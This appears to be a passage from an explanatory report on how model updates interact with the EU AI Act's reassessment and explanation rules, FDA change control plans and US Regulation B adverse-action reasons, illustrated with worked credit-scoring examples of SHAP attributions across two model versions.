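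Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. SysArt, a technology vendor, summarises this as a change after deployment that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance. It advises companies to check every model update against this definition.

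Recital 128 of the EU AI Act calls for a new assessment when a system's intended purpose changes, or when any other change "may affect" its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The words "may affect" make this test broader than the Act's definition of a substantial modification. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves, so a cautious provider would use the broader test and another might not.

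The Act exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after deployment if the provider determined those changes at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This is the 2024 wording, which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes* calls this learning automatic adaptation.

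A lender that retrains its model by hand every month may not have a system that "continues to learn" in this sense. Either way, planned retraining should not need a new assessment, because the definition of substantial modification excludes any change foreseen or planned in the first assessment.

Suppose a lender documents a plan to retrain its model every month on new repayment records, keeping the same features and a minimum accuracy. The earlier update from weights of (2, 1) to (3, 1) would fall within the plan if the new version met that minimum, even though it changes applicants' attributions. Adding a feature, such as length of residence, would fall outside the plan, and the lender would have to decide whether the addition affects compliance.

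The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar system for medical devices. Manufacturers generally have to submit a new marketing application if a software change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. But they can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

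FDA (2024) recommends that a predetermined change control plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. For each change, the methods must cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*. The impact assessment compares the benefits with the risks and covers the effect on the device as a whole. The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025.

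None of the four topics is specifically about explanations. For example, a device might detect tumours on chest X-rays and show doctors a heat map. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals if the device still detects 90% of tumours. A retrained version could meet this standard but highlight different parts of the image, because networks with similar accuracy can have very different attributions. If doctors rely on the heat map, the manufacturer should test that too, for instance by checking how often its peak falls on a tumour that radiologists have marked. Adapting the device to a different kind of scan would be outside this plan, so the manufacturer would have to consider whether the change needs a new application.

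### When the EU rules apply

In 2026, the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, as reported in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

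The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the article applies from August 2, 2026, and the Omnibus does not appear to change that date. The right to an explanation is therefore formally in force already.

Article 86 may not yet help people who are refused credit by a private lender. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service when the new requirements start only if their design changes significantly from that date on. For credit models, the date is December 2, 2027, so this rule covers every model in use today. Read literally, it exempts these models from everything in the Act except the prohibitions, so Article 86 would not apply to them.

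An update could therefore create a duty to explain decisions where none existed before. If a lender kept its 2026 model and significantly changed its design in 2028, Article 86 would apply from then on. Article 111(2) has no test for whether retraining a model without changing its design would also create this duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if they do not change.

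### Whether attributions count as legal reasons

The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar".

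For a model that adds up a separate score for each factor, this is the same calculation as interventional SHAP with the comparison group as the reference data. The earlier formula wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) still applies, with the group's average as μᵢ. The strongest argument for using SHAP values as legal reasons is that, for such models, they exactly match an accepted method.

However, the commentary lets the lender calculate the averages while developing the system or using it, and this choice can change the reasons. The table uses invented averages and an applicant with a credit shortfall of x₁ = 1 and an income shortfall of x₂ = 3. The lender rejects the applicant because the risk score, 2x₁ + x₂, exceeds 4.

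| Comparison group | Average shortfalls (credit, income) | Contributions (credit, income) |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants, during development | (0, 0) | (2, 3) |
| All applicants, during use | (0, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Applicants who only just passed | (1.2, 1.4) | (−0.4, 1.6) |

Income is the main reason in the first row and credit in the second. In the third row, credit is not a reason, because this applicant's credit score is better than the group's average. The commentary appears to allow all three comparisons, so a lender could give different reasons by updating the reference data without changing the model.

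The commentary is harder to apply to a neural network, which has no separate score for each factor. A lender can still compute SHAP values, but it cannot compare them with the results of the accepted methods to show that they are substantially similar. Krishna and colleagues also found that different explainers often disagree about the same prediction, so it is difficult to argue that any one list of factors is the accurate one.

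Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems are a less serious problem for these notices. They show that a SHAP value may not reveal how a small change in a feature would affect the output, but a notice does not have to tell applicants what effect such a change would have. The theorems matter more if the lender presents the reasons as advice.

Conditional SHAP can conflict with the commentary more directly because, unlike interventional SHAP, it can assign a score to a feature that the model does not use. In the earlier example of a model that uses only the credit shortfall, this applicant would get 0.5 for credit and 1.5 for income, making income the main reason. That explanation would be wrong, because the commentary requires reasons to relate only to factors "actually scored".

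In the EU, the dispute is partly about what the right to an explanation is for. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 of the AI Act must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. AlgoSoc's opinion piece *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) welcomes the right but questions its practical impact.

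Under BEUC's reading, a list of attributions would rarely be enough. Someone who wants to challenge a refusal may need to know what data the lender used, so that they can correct errors, and whether staff could have overruled the model. Even on a narrower reading, Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure, which attributions do not provide. The same list of features could therefore satisfy Regulation B but not Article 86.

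### One refusal and two versions

Suppose the applicant at (1, 3) completes an application on March 1, and version 1 of the model refuses it the next day. A week later, the lender deploys version 2, which also scores the applicant's length of residence:

- Version 1: 2x₁ + x₂
- Version 2: 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃

Here x₃ is the shortfall in length of residence, which is 2 for this applicant. With reference means of zero, the attributions under version 1 are 2 for credit and 3 for income. Under version 2, they are 3 for credit, 3 for income and 4 for residence, which now has the largest attribution.

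Under Regulation B, a US lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision, so it might not prepare the notice until version 2 is live. If its software then uses version 2 to explain a decision made with version 1, the notice will give length of residence as the main reason, which is inaccurate because version 1 never scored it. The correct reasons are income and credit, and the lender does not have to send new reasons when it deploys version 2.

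The safest approach is for the lender to compute and store the attributions when it makes the decision. It should also keep version 1, the applicant's data as the model received it, the reference data and the explainer's settings, so it can check the explanation if someone disputes it. Regulation B has its own record-retention rules, mentioned in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, but the lender can't recalculate an attribution from a stored application alone. An EU lender subject to Article 86 has even more reason to keep version 1, because the applicant might request an explanation months later.

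The EU lender would also have to decide whether version 2 is a substantial modification. If the original documentation did not plan for a new feature, and adding it affects compliance, the provider must carry out a new conformity assessment. That assessment would apply to the use of version 2 from then on and would not change the explanation of the March refusal. Regulation B's rules on reasons do not require a new assessment for an update, although US banks must also consider their regulators' guidance on model risk. Burlingham reports in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* that federal agencies recently made that guidance more flexible.

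Neither Article 86 nor Regulation B requires the lender to give advice that will work under version 2. Suppose the applicant reads that income was the main reason for the refusal, then earns more and cuts the income shortfall from 3 to 2. Version 1 would give a score of 4 and approve the loan, but version 2 gives 9 and refuses it. The first notice was still accurate. The applicant is entitled to an explanation of the second refusal, and that explanation would have to mention length of residence.

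If the lender had promised approval in return for the higher income, laws on contracts or misleading statements might apply. Old advice often fails after the model is updated, and technical guarantees cover only limited kinds of change. A lender that chooses to give advice should therefore state which version of the model the advice is based on and how long the lender will honour it.
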